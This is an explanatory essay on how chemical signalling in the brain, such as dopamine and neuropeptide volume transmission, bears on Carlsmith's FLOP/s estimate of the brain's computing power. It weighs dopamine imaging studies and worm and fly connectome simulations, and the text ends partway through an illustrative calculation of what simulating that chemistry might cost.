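# Volume transmission and neuromodulation in estimates of the brain's computing power

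## How chemical signals spread beyond the synapse

Some forecasters of advanced AI estimate how much computing the human brain does, use that figure as a rough guide to what a machine would need, and ask when computers that powerful will become affordable. They usually measure computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

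Nobody can read a FLOP/s figure off the brain directly, so the estimate has to go by way of the brain's parts. A neuron is a cell that signals by brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which run down its output fibre, the axon. A synapse is a junction where an axon all but touches another cell. When a spike gets there, the axon releases a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Most estimates, including much of Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, count these crossings:

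FLOP/s ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOPs per spike through synapse

That product leaves out chemicals that leak from synapses or are released outside them. Neurons release a good deal of both into the fluid between cells, where the molecules drift until they meet a cell with the right receptor. Whether a forecaster can safely ignore these chemicals depends on what they do, how far they travel and how fast, and neuroscientists still disagree about some of this.

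### Two modes of communication

Two findings fit poorly with the picture of the brain as a wired circuit. Monoamines, a family of small signalling molecules that includes dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, were found in the fluid at a distance from any synaptic ending. Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons also release, were released in one place and had their receptors in another. According to *Extrasynaptic exocytosis and its mechanisms* (2012), these findings led Kjell Fuxe of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and his colleagues, including Luigi Agnati of the University of Modena, to propose a second mode of communication in 1986. One of their papers that year compared the nerve endings that hold two opioid peptides with the receptors for opiates, region by region in the rat brain.

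They called the familiar mode wiring transmission and the new one volume transmission. *Understanding wiring and volume transmission* (2010) restates the main criterion for distinguishing them, which is whether the channel has well-defined physical boundaries. An axon with its synapses has them, and so does a gap junction, a pore that joins two cells directly, but the winding, fluid-filled spaces between cells do not. *Volume transmission in the CNS and its relevance for neuropsychopharmacology* (Zoli, Jansson and colleagues, 1999) describes the contrast as a ratio of sources to targets. Each release site signals to one receiving site in wiring transmission and to many in volume transmission. In volume transmission, the sending cell does not select its targets, though only cells with the receptor respond.

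Diffusion blurs the exact timing of spikes, so Zoli and colleagues thought volume transmission was unlikely to use a code that depends on that timing. They expected it to convey something closer to an average firing rate.

### From release to clearance

Dopamine is the best-studied case, mostly in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that matters for movement and reward. Dopamine axons branch densely there and have small swellings, called varicosities, packed with vesicles, which are membrane sacs full of transmitter. A spike lets calcium into the axon, which makes a vesicle fuse with the cell's outer membrane. The vesicle then releases a few thousand to tens of thousands of dopamine molecules, according to figures reviewed in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024). Neuropeptides are stored in larger vesicles, which the cell has to transport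 from its body down the axon, and their release generally requires strong stimulation. Some release is even slower, as in one large serotonin neuron of the leech, where ten spikes in quick succession trigger release from the cell body that begins tens of seconds later and lasts for minutes.

The molecules then diffuse. The fluid they move through takes up about a fifth of brain tissue, and they have to go round the cells in their way. Physiologists measure the detour by the tortuosity, λ = √(D/D*), where D is the diffusion coefficient in free liquid and D* the apparent one in tissue. Zoli and colleagues give λ as about 1.5 for small molecules and 2.5 for large ones such as the protein albumin, which means that tissue slows the first roughly twofold and the second sixfold. The average time to cover a distance x grows with its square:

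t ≈ x²/2D*

The time a transmitter takes to diffuse rises with the square of the distance. A small transmitter crosses a synaptic gap in a few microseconds, but it needs about a tenth of a second to travel 10 micrometres, ten seconds to travel 100, and more than 16 minutes to travel a millimetre. It also becomes more dilute as it spreads. Özçete and colleagues put dopamine at hundreds of millimolar at the mouth of a fusing vesicle, and at nanomolar levels, around a hundred million times lower, a few milliseconds later and some micrometres away.

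Once a signaling molecule binds, the type of receptor determines how quickly the cell responds. At a fast synapse, the receptor is itself a channel, which opens and lets current flow. Volume transmission mostly uses metabotropic receptors, which have no channel and instead start chemical reactions inside the cell. A dopamine receptor, for example, activates a G protein on the inner side of the membrane. The G protein can act on nearby ion channels, and it can also raise or lower the level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that alters other proteins. The effect on channels is faster. In brain slices, currents through channels coupled to D2 dopamine receptors begin within tens of milliseconds. Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, imaged dopamine and cyclic AMP together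 in cultured neurons and found that cyclic AMP rose about four seconds after dopamine in cells with D1 receptors.

Within the first few micrometres, a dopamine signal weakens mainly through dilution. Beyond that, a transporter protein, which cocaine blocks, pumps the molecules back into dopamine axons. Serotonin and norepinephrine axons are much sparser, so a drifting molecule is less likely to run into a transporter, and reuptake probably limits the spread of these chemicals less. Enzymes in the fluid break down acetylcholine and neuropeptides.

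| Signal | Typical distance from release to receptor | Time to an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transmitter at a synapse | Tens of nanometres | About 1 millisecond |
| Dopamine | Up to a few micrometres for a single release | Tens of milliseconds for currents, seconds for cyclic AMP |
| Neuropeptide | Perhaps tens to hundreds of micrometres | Seconds to minutes |

The bottom row is the least certain. Its distance comes from *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*, a review of neurons that release a peptide alongside a classical transmitter, and its time comes from Zoli and colleagues' general range for volume transmission over such distances. Other authors point to gaps of millimetres between peptide-releasing axons and the matching receptors, but these gaps do not show that the peptide reaches the receptors. A peptide would take well over a quarter of an hour to diffuse one millimetre,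 and enzymes would attack it all the way. Currents in the brain's fluid could carry it faster, and Zoli and colleagues allow for that, but Özçete and colleagues conclude that the real signalling distances are not well understood.

### An effect, a route and a class of molecule

Volume transmission and neuromodulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. They are easy to equate because dopamine and serotonin fit both terms. Duke University's *Volume transmission*, an introductory web page, states that volume transmission "is also called neuromodulation".

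Neuromodulation is an effect in which a chemical changes how a neuron responds to its other inputs. Volume transmission is a route for signals, and *Intercellular communication in the brain* (Agnati and Zoli, 1995) deliberately defines it without reference to which cell sends the signal or which substance carries it. Neuropeptides are a class of molecule. Glutamate, the most common fast transmitter, can spill out of one synapse and act on receptors at the next, which is volume transmission even though glutamate is not classed as a neuromodulator. Serotonin is a standard example of a neuromodulator, but one of its receptor types is an ion channel, through which it excites some neurons within a few milliseconds.

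Acetylcholine can act through synapses or by volume transmission. It is an ordinary synaptic transmitter where nerve meets muscle. In the striatum, however, the axons that release it rarely form synapses, and they touch dopamine axons no more often than chance would predict. Yet Özçete and colleagues describe experiments in which a pulse of acetylcholine made dopamine axons fire within a few milliseconds. They interpret this as fast volume transmission, which suggests that volume transmission need not be slow.

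In the cortex, the evidence leans against a strong diffuse signal. Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, note that published estimates of the share of acetylcholine varicosities with a synaptic contact range from 14% to 66%. They built a simulation of a patch of rat sensory cortex that could deliver acetylcholine by synaptic or volume release. Synaptic release, or weak volume release, matched the behaviour of real tissue better than a strong diffuse signal did. The simulation leaves out the reactions inside the cell and represents each modulator as an added electrical conductance, so its results are only suggestive.

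A count of synaptic events includes acetylcholine that acts at a synapse, even if the computation assigned to each event leaves out its later effects on the cell. The count entirely excludes acetylcholine that diffuses through the extracellular space.

### How far dopamine really spreads

In the older view, dopamine spread diffusely through the striatum. This view rested on electron microscopy, which showed that most varicosities face no obvious partner, and on probes in the extracellular fluid, which detected a low, steady background of dopamine. Özçete and colleagues accept the first observation but reject much of what others inferred from it. By the count they rely on, only about 1% of dopamine varicosities form a synaptic contact. But only about a quarter of varicosities contain the protein machinery that holds vesicles ready for release, and those release dopamine quickly and reliably.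 They think the steady background, about 2 nanomolar, is probably an artefact of probes that average over large volumes and long times, and that measurements at a finer scale would show brief bursts of dopamine with no steady level.

In a proposed model of overlapping domains, each release of dopamine reaches only the receptors within about a micrometre when the neurons fire at their resting rate. When many neurons fire bursts together, the areas reached by separate releases merge, and dopamine reaches receptors that no single release could. *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* simulates the resting state with one release site in every 25 cubic micrometres of the upper striatum. Each neuron fires four times a second, and each spike has a 6% chance of causing a release at a given site, so a site releases dopamine about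 once every four seconds.

Recent experiments provide further evidence that dopamine signalling can be spatially precise. Yee, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete spatiotemporal encoding of striatal dopamine transmission*, recorded from striatal neurons while activating a few release sites, and saw separate D2 responses at different spots along a single cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its input. Neuroscience News' article on the study, *Dopamine Acts Locally, Not Globally*, also describes broader signals with slower, more widespread effects, although its title suggests that the result refutes broad signalling.

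Bulumulla and colleagues make the strongest case yet that dopamine is released at something close to a synapse. They grew dopamine neurons together with cortical or striatal neurons on a film of sensors that glows where dopamine appears, with enough resolution to distinguish individual varicosities. On average, about a third of the varicosities in view released dopamine. The active ones lay against the dendrites or cell bodies of neurons, and varicosities that touched cells without dopamine receptors stayed silent. To see the receptors, the team bred mice with a small molecular tag on the D1 or D2 receptor. In culture, 75% of active varicosities lay within a micrometre of a cluster of D2 receptors, compared with 41% of silent ones.

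Bulumulla and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in a dish form contacts very readily, so their results from intact brain tissue deserve more weight. Those results are more mixed. Receptor clusters lay closer to dopamine varicosities than expected by chance. When the team randomly shuffled the positions of the D1 clusters on the computer, the number of contacts fell by half in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. It fell by only about a sixth in the striatum, where dopamine axons are densest, so most of the contacts there could be coincidence. Only 9% to 43% of receptor clusters, depending on the region and the receptor type, adjoined a varicosity. If the others respond to dopamine, it has to reach them by diffusion. The team therefore proposes a hybrid, with precise contacts at the core and spillover around them. *Cryo-correlative light and electron tomography of dopaminergic axonal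 varicosities*, another recent imaging study, supports non-synaptic action, at least on the synapses that run from cortex to striatum.

Dopamine does not seem to be broadcast evenly through the striatum, at least at rest, but the claim that release generally requires a synapse-like contact rests mainly on cultured cells. Nobody has comparable measurements for serotonin, norepinephrine and the peptides. A modeller can represent a chemical with one number for a whole region if it fills the region evenly, but may need a number for every patch if it comes and goes in patches. The patches are small; Colangelo and colleagues set the reach of a release at 2 micrometres for dopamine and 5 for acetylcholine.

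### The crab's stomach

These chemicals matter to a forecaster because they have large effects, which are clearest in a very small circuit. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has spent decades studying the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of some 25 to 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Its two main rhythms are the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second and pumps and filters food, and the gastric mill rhythm, which is several times slower and moves a set of teeth inside the stomach. Physiologists have mapped the connections between the neurons, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish of salt water, so an experimenter can change the chemistry without changing the connections.

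Blocking the nerve that normally carries modulators to the ganglion slows or stops the pyloric rhythm. Adding a modulator to the bath can restart it, but the resulting rhythm depends on the modulator. One speeds up the cycle, another silences a particular neuron or lengthens its bursts, and the order in which the cells fire can change. Some neurons leave the pyloric rhythm and join the gastric mill rhythm. The synapses all remain, but the modulators change how strongly some of them act and which ion channels the neurons have available, so the same parts form a different working circuit. In the living animal, the ganglion sits inside an artery, so hormones in the blood reach all its cells at once.

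Predicting which of these rhythms the ganglion will produce requires more than a map of its synapses, but the experiment also shows that the extra information needed can be small. In the dish, it consists of the name and concentration of the chemical in the bath and some knowledge of how each neuron responds to it.

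## How Carlsmith's report budgets for these signals

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a bridge but not whether a better design would need fewer. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

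Of the four methods he tried, Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the signals that cells send one another. A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can simplify or ignore the rest. On this principle dopamine and neuropeptides belong in the sum, and the formula has a place for them:

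total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling mechanisms

Standard neuron signalling means spikes and synapses, and learning means the changes that experience makes to them. Neuromodulation comes under the last term.

### The main range

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron fires 10 or 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy and the brain has little to spare. One energy budget he relies on, from Lennie (2003), implies an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, or 0.94 under assumptions that all understate the energy each spike uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

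At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, he allows 100. That covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way the current at a synapse rises and fades, and leaves some room for complications.

| Component | Low budget | High budget | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
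| Synaptic transmission | 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Firing decisions | 100 FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | Under 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse | Under 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Other signalling mechanisms | – | – | No meaningful increase |

Carlsmith's budget for firing decisions covers the computation that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes. The low figure is based on one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds. The high figure is based on recalculating the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, every 0.1 milliseconds. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the task needs. For learning, a simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it might take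 three to five FLOPs per update, and he allows up to 100 in case the brain does something more elaborate.

Three such ranges add up to about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith leaves the answer at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are too rough to justify the extra digit. With rounding this coarse, the published range would hardly change even if chemical signals needed as many FLOP/s as synaptic transmission. He makes the stronger claim that the other mechanisms will not need comparable FLOP/s. An omission also matters more if the true figure is near the bottom of the range. An extra 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would raise an estimate of 10¹³ about a hundredfold, but an estimate of 10¹⁷ by only 1%.

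### Important but cheap

Under the heading "Other chemical signals", Carlsmith discusses neuropeptides, gases such as nitric oxide, and endocannabinoids, which are fatty molecules that pass straight through cell membranes. He also includes neuromodulators, which he defines as chemicals that regulate groups of neurons. He compares these signals with five other mechanisms outside the standard picture, among them electrical synapses and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Of the six, he rates the evidence of a role in task performance as "strong" only for chemical signals. These signals change how a neuron turns input into output, alter the dynamics of whole circuits, and help to control learning.

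Carlsmith adds nothing to his budget for these signals, because he is asking whether a mechanism meaningfully increases a budget that already covers standard signalling and learning. A mechanism can be indispensable without doing so. In the crab's stomach ganglion, for example, modulators have large effects but take little information to specify. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with stressing the distinction between a mechanism's importance and its effect on the budget.

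Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar point about the same animal in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020). He observed that modulators can put the ganglion into many different states, but that the fast computation within any one state is fairly easy to understand. He suggested that the whole brain may be like this. But Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the ganglion's chemistry also helps it pass smoothly from one mode to another, and that most computational models cannot reproduce those transitions. A set of low-compute models, one for each state, could therefore still leave out part of what the circuit does.

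### Speed

Diffusion and metabotropic receptors are mostly slow, and Carlsmith reasons that slow parts can do less useful computing per second, just as slow components make a computer less powerful. In a simulation, a quantity that changes over seconds might need updating once a second, while a neuron's voltage needs updating a thousand times a second. A thousand slow quantities would then take as much computation as one fast one.

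Marblestone told Carlsmith that it is hard to rule out these signals needing a lot of computing in total. Processes such as neuropeptide signalling are slow, but they could be very numerous, with many possible states and complex interactions. He pointed to work by Stephen Smith and colleagues on the number of neuropeptides in the cortex. Carlsmith cites the same group's evidence, from patterns of gene activity, that dozens of separate peptide networks link cortical neurons. Gene activity shows which cells can make a peptide or its receptor, but it is weak evidence of how often they use them.

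Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, which is within Carlsmith's range, and he thought thousands would be very strange. Carlsmith makes a related point about learning, which is just as poorly understood. He argues that being unable to rule out a high number is not a reason to make it the best guess. That seems right, though the high number should still get some probability.

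Marder objected to the argument from speed on the grounds that slow and fast processes interact. Carlsmith quotes from Open Philanthropy's record of their talk, *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020). In her view, neuroscientists sometimes treat short-term and long-term changes as if they were separate, partly because of the limits of their experiments and models. Carlsmith accepts that a model could need much more computation if it had to update every relevant variable as often as the fastest one.

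A slow process can interact with fast ones without being updated at every step. A program can hold a dopamine level fixed for a hundred steps, use it in each one, and then update it. This reduces computation less when the slow process depends on fast events. Marblestone gives the example of a kind of learning rule in which a synapse sets a temporary flag based on recent spikes, and a later chemical signal makes the change permanent. The change is slow, but setting the flags requires fast computation.

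Carlsmith's framing of the argument also leaves a gap. He lists six lengths of time that might matter and says that he will mostly use three: how long a signal takes to set off, to arrive and to have its effect. All three are delays, and a delay does not limit a rate. Letters may each take two days to arrive, yet thousands can arrive every hour. The argument from speed is therefore incomplete without an argument about how often the signals are sent.

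Not all of these signals are slow, since dopamine and acetylcholine can sometimes act quickly. Carlsmith allows for such cases by calling his description a coarse picture of a very diverse set of signals.

### Spatial precision

Many of these chemicals act on groups of cells. Carlsmith quotes Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig, who in a 2008 review called peptides "public announcements", sent from one population of neurons to another. Carlsmith thinks parts that exchange individual messages are better equipped for complex computing than parts that all receive the same message.

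Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory regards neuromodulation as the brain's dominant form of global signalling and thinks it may be very important to how a model functions. But he expects it to add little computational burden, because a global signal takes fewer bits to specify, "almost by definition" (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, 2019).

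This is a good argument about the computation needed to send a signal, but it doesn't cover the computation needed to respond to one. A single dopamine level may reach a million synapses, and if each reacts according to its own receptors and recent history, the model has a million reactions to compute. Marblestone also raised this possibility, imagining a synapse that "decides" what effect a spike will have from several factors, including which neuromodulators are present and in what combination. Neuromodulation would then increase the FLOPs needed for every spike through synapse, rather than add a small separate term to the total. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs has room for some of this, but his low figure of one FLOP has none.

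The argument also depends on the signal being global. If dopamine release is as patchy as the recent experiments suggest, all of them later than Carlsmith's report, much of the reduction in computation that Zador had in mind disappears. Even a smooth signal can take a lot of computation if the model has to calculate how it spreads. Carlsmith makes this point about the electric fields around neurons, which he also calls imprecise but thinks could plausibly take many FLOP/s to simulate. The same point seems to apply equally to a diffusing chemical.

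### Frequency

Leng and Ludwig estimated that a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single vesicle of peptide. At Carlsmith's average firing rates, that would take from seven minutes to more than an hour, although neurons that fire in bursts would take less time. They also estimated that each cell releases about one vesicle of oxytocin, a peptide hormone, every few seconds. Release may be this sparing partly because it uses up so much material. A peptide vesicle can hold more than ten times as many messenger molecules as an ordinary one, and the neuron cannot recover the peptide or reuse the vesicle.

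Suppose all 10¹¹ neurons released peptide as often as an oxytocin cell, about one vesicle every three seconds, which is probably generous. The brain would then have about 3 × 10¹⁰ releases a second, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses. Each release would have to take about 300 to 30,000 FLOPs to match a budget of one FLOP per spike through synapse. The lower figure is conceivable, because one release can reach many cells and affect each of them for minutes. The upper figure looks hard to reach unless the model includes a good deal of the chemistry inside each cell.

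The 400-spike figure, however, covers only peptides and comes from the neural lobe, the rear part of the pituitary gland, where neurons release hormones into the blood. Peptide release in the cortex may work differently. Dopamine release is much more common. In the striatum simulation described earlier, a given site releases dopamine on about one spike in 17. Carlsmith calls rarity a fairly straightforward reason to budget less, though no guarantee, and for peptides it is probably his best physical argument. He gives no comparable figure for dopamine, serotonin or acetylcholine.

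### Overlap with learning

Neuromodulators help determine when synapses change, so Carlsmith suggests that the learning budget may already cover some of what they do. This is plausible for dopamine. Marblestone described a typical rule in which a synapse gets stronger if the neurons on both sides were active and dopamine was present within the last three seconds or so. Adding dopamine to such a rule takes perhaps one more multiplication, and he expected rules of this kind to need no more than ten to a hundred times the basic budget of one FLOP per spike through a synapse.

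But these signals only partly overlap with learning. When a modulator switches the crab's ganglion from one rhythm to another, the circuit has learned nothing, and no learning rule would reproduce the switch. Carlsmith claims only that "some" of the contributions may fall under learning. He also names learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method, so counting the computation for these signals under learning does not make the amount any better known.

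### Deference to the field

Carlsmith says he bases his guess about the other mechanisms primarily on his sense of how computational neuroscientists see them. As he understands it, they think spikes, synapses and synaptic change do most of the brain's information processing and everything else is secondary. He finds the physical arguments compatible with that view and is inclined to defer to it, but he adds that it may come mainly from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

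That worry is somewhat justified here because, as Carlsmith observes elsewhere in the report, researchers are unlikely to build theories around things they cannot see or manipulate. For instance, the older view that dopamine spreads evenly rested partly on measurements from coarse probes.

Carlsmith also did not try to interview a representative sample of experts, and he thinks his selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Some of the experts, for instance, had recommended one another. Several told him that their colleagues would not emphasise these other mechanisms much, but readers cannot check those remarks because they are not in the published notes. The notes that Open Philanthropy did publish are summaries approved by the experts, not transcripts. They show less consensus on neuromodulation than the word "deference" suggests, with firm support from Zador, qualified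 agreement from Marblestone and a warning from Marder about timescales.

The way Carlsmith put the question to experts may also have had some influence. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019) lists the categories he offered Druckmann, a neuroscientist at Stanford. "Canonical" neuron signalling and learning each have their own heading, while neuromodulation appears with glia among the "alternative signaling mechanisms". An expert who accepts these categories has already partly accepted that neuromodulation is an extra. Marblestone found a similar list reasonable, but he brought up neuromodulators while discussing what happens at an ordinary synapse.

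### Where the doubt returns

After presenting the range, Carlsmith lists reasons it could be too low. One is that other signalling mechanisms, with neuromodulation and glia as prominent candidates, might add substantially to the computation required. Another is the interaction between timescales that Marder described. He also lists reasons the range could be too high, and on balance finds those more convincing. For example, groups of thousands of neurons often behave as if they had only about ten independent variables, so a model might not need to follow every cell or its chemistry.

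In an appendix, Carlsmith gives his probabilities for one kind of model. The model must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain, and it may include other things.

| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
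| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

Carlsmith's median is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The two lowest rows leave almost no room for chemical signals. He says the first requires everything beyond basic signalling, including the alternative mechanisms, to take less than one FLOP per spike through synapse. The second starts from the common assumption that such mechanisms are negligible. The third adds a factor of 100 for complications that came up in his research, which could cover a moderately computationally demanding form of neuromodulation.

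Carlsmith puts the remaining 25% of his probability above 10¹⁷, but he does not reserve any of it for neuromodulation by name. His main reasons are the very large artificial networks that some researchers needed to imitate a single neuron, and the chance that a model must update each synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. He accounts for chemistry through the general computational demands of simulating chemical processes and through his allowance for mistakes he has not thought of. Starting from his median, chemical signals would have to require about a hundred times as much computation as everything else in the model to push the total past 10¹⁷.

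## What models without these signals miss, and what adding them would cost

Carlsmith relied heavily on neuroscientists' beliefs about chemical signals because few experiments had compared a wiring diagram with the signals that pass through a living brain. Researchers have since made that comparison in a worm and a fly, with quite different results.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and was the first animal with a complete connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used brief light pulses to activate single neurons in the worm's head. They tracked the other neurons' responses with a fluorescent protein that detects calcium, which rises when a neuron becomes active. They studied 113 worms, holding each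 one still for up to 40 minutes and stimulating a neuron every 30 seconds.

The experiment covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,314 of them (6%), activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The statistical test was strict, and most pairs met neither the standard for a connection nor a separate standard for the absence of one.

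The team then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used gene activity to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation's R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so it predicted the real responses less accurately than assuming the average response for every pair. The fit improved when the team adjusted the strengths and signs to match the real responses as closely as possible, but it was still poor as long as they added no new connections.

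To find out how much of this was due to chemical signals, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack the protein UNC-31. Neurons need it to release peptides and monoamines from large vesicles, but ordinary synapses should work without it. The mutants' responses matched the connectome better than those of normal worms, though still poorly. Chemical signals therefore account for some of the mismatch, but much of it must have other causes, such as synaptic properties that the connectome does not record.

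In 53 of the 1,314 pairs (4%), the connection was present in normal worms and reliably absent in the mutants. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because the count excludes pairs that communicate through both synapses and peptides. Some of the 53 may still depend partly on synapses, since a signal can travel one step by peptide and the next by synapse. The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which makes several peptides but has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay almost silent. All three have receptors for RID's peptides, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

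These responses developed within seconds, about as quickly as those of other connections. This is evidence against treating peptides purely as a slow background influence, at least in an animal as small as a worm. Peptides travel only very short distances in a worm, and Randi and colleagues point out that a larger brain may limit their speed and reach.

### A map of possible peptide signals

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, worked out which of the worm's neurons could signal to each other by peptide. They selected 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene, using laboratory tests that had matched peptides to the receptors they activate. They looked up which neurons use each gene, and counted a connection wherever one neuron makes the peptide, another makes the receptor, and their fibres run through the same bundle.

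The resulting network contains 34% of all possible connections, or 44% if peptides can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. Only about 5% of the pairs that peptides could link also have a synapse. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet the worm dies without them. On the peptide map, they have strong connections in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

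The molecular equipment exists for a third of all possible connections, but nobody has measured signals along most of these routes. The much smaller number from the stimulation experiment is consistent with that figure, because a peptide may make a neuron more excitable without causing any immediate activity, and Randi and colleagues did not design their experiment to detect that.

The monoamine network seems to have a simpler layout than the peptide network. An earlier map in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) showed it to be star-like, with a few hub neurons broadcasting to many others. A modeller could represent much of this network with a few numbers. In the peptide network, by contrast, more than half of all the neurons belong to the densely connected core.

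### A fly model that does well without them

The best evidence on the other side comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates more than 127,000 neurons from the fly's connectome. The neurons all follow the same rule, adding up their inputs, letting the total leak away over time, and firing if it reaches a threshold. The connectome sets the strength of each connection, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The model contains no neuromodulators and has only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage.

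They checked 164 of its predictions, mainly about how the fly extends its feeding tube in response to tastes and how it grooms its antennae. Of these, 91% agreed with experiments. The wiring mattered. Firing the simulated sugar-sensing neurons activated the main motor neuron for feeding in every run, but in only one run out of 100 after the team shuffled the connection strengths.

The 91% accuracy somewhat overstates the model's performance, because many of the predictions were easy. In one set of experiments, the team activated 106 types of cell in turn and checked whether the fly extended its feeding tube. Only 14 types had this effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92. The model was right for 101. More impressively, it identified 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Excluding these experiments, its accuracy was 84%.

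One of the model's failures seems to come from a missing chemical signal. Flies need a type of neuron called Usnea to respond normally to sugar, but the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through peptides. They reduced the activity of a gene needed to make peptides in Usnea neurons alone, and this affected the flies in the same way as silencing the neurons.

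The fly and worm models were tested too differently to show that flies depend less on chemical signals than worms do. Tests of the fly model mostly required yes-or-no predictions about two short, well-studied reflexes, while the worm simulation had to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs. The fly model also has no variable for internal states such as hunger, so it cannot predict how a meal would change the fly's response to sugar. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly on circuits with extensive neuromodulation.

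### Missing information and missing FLOP/s

A connectome can lack information essential for predicting behaviour even if the missing process takes very little computation to simulate. Suppose a simulation of the worm tracked all 92 peptide–receptor pairings in each of its 302 neurons, updating each pairing ten times a second and using 10 FLOPs per update. That would take about 3 million FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. So simulating the worm's known peptide signalling might take about as much computation as simulating a single mouse neuron.

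Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes peptides, even though ordinary consumer hardware can run such simulations. Modellers lack measurements of when each neuron releases its peptides, how far the peptides get, and what each receptor does to the cell. Fluorescent sensors can now show signalling chemicals in living animals, but only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist.

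According to the same report, models of larger brains also mostly omit neuromodulation, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful model needs. The rat cortex simulation by Colangelo and colleagues does include neuromodulation, but in a simplified form that requires little extra computation.

Physicists have understood the diffusion equation since the nineteenth century, but solving it in fine detail throughout a brain would take an enormous amount of computation. Carlsmith assumes that the right software is available, so missing computation would raise his estimate but missing information would not.

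### What the chemistry might cost

The calculations below are illustrations rather than published estimates. They combine figures from the literature with round numbers, and the results depend heavily on how a model represents the chemistry.

The simplest approach is to count peptide releases and the neurons each one could affect. The earlier estimate, which gave every neuron the release rate of an oxytocin cell, was 3 × 10¹⁰ releases a second. A 1.4-litre brain has on average one neuron per 14,000 cubic micrometres, so a peptide that spreads 100 micrometres in every direction would pass the cell bodies of about 300 neurons. At 10 FLOPs per neuron for each release, the total is 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the peptide spreads only 20 micrometres, it passes about two cell bodies and the total falls below 10¹² FLOP/s.

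A model could instead keep a running record of how each neuron's receptors are responding. With 100 chemicals, ten updates a second and 10 FLOPs per update, this takes:

10¹¹ neurons × 100 × 10 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

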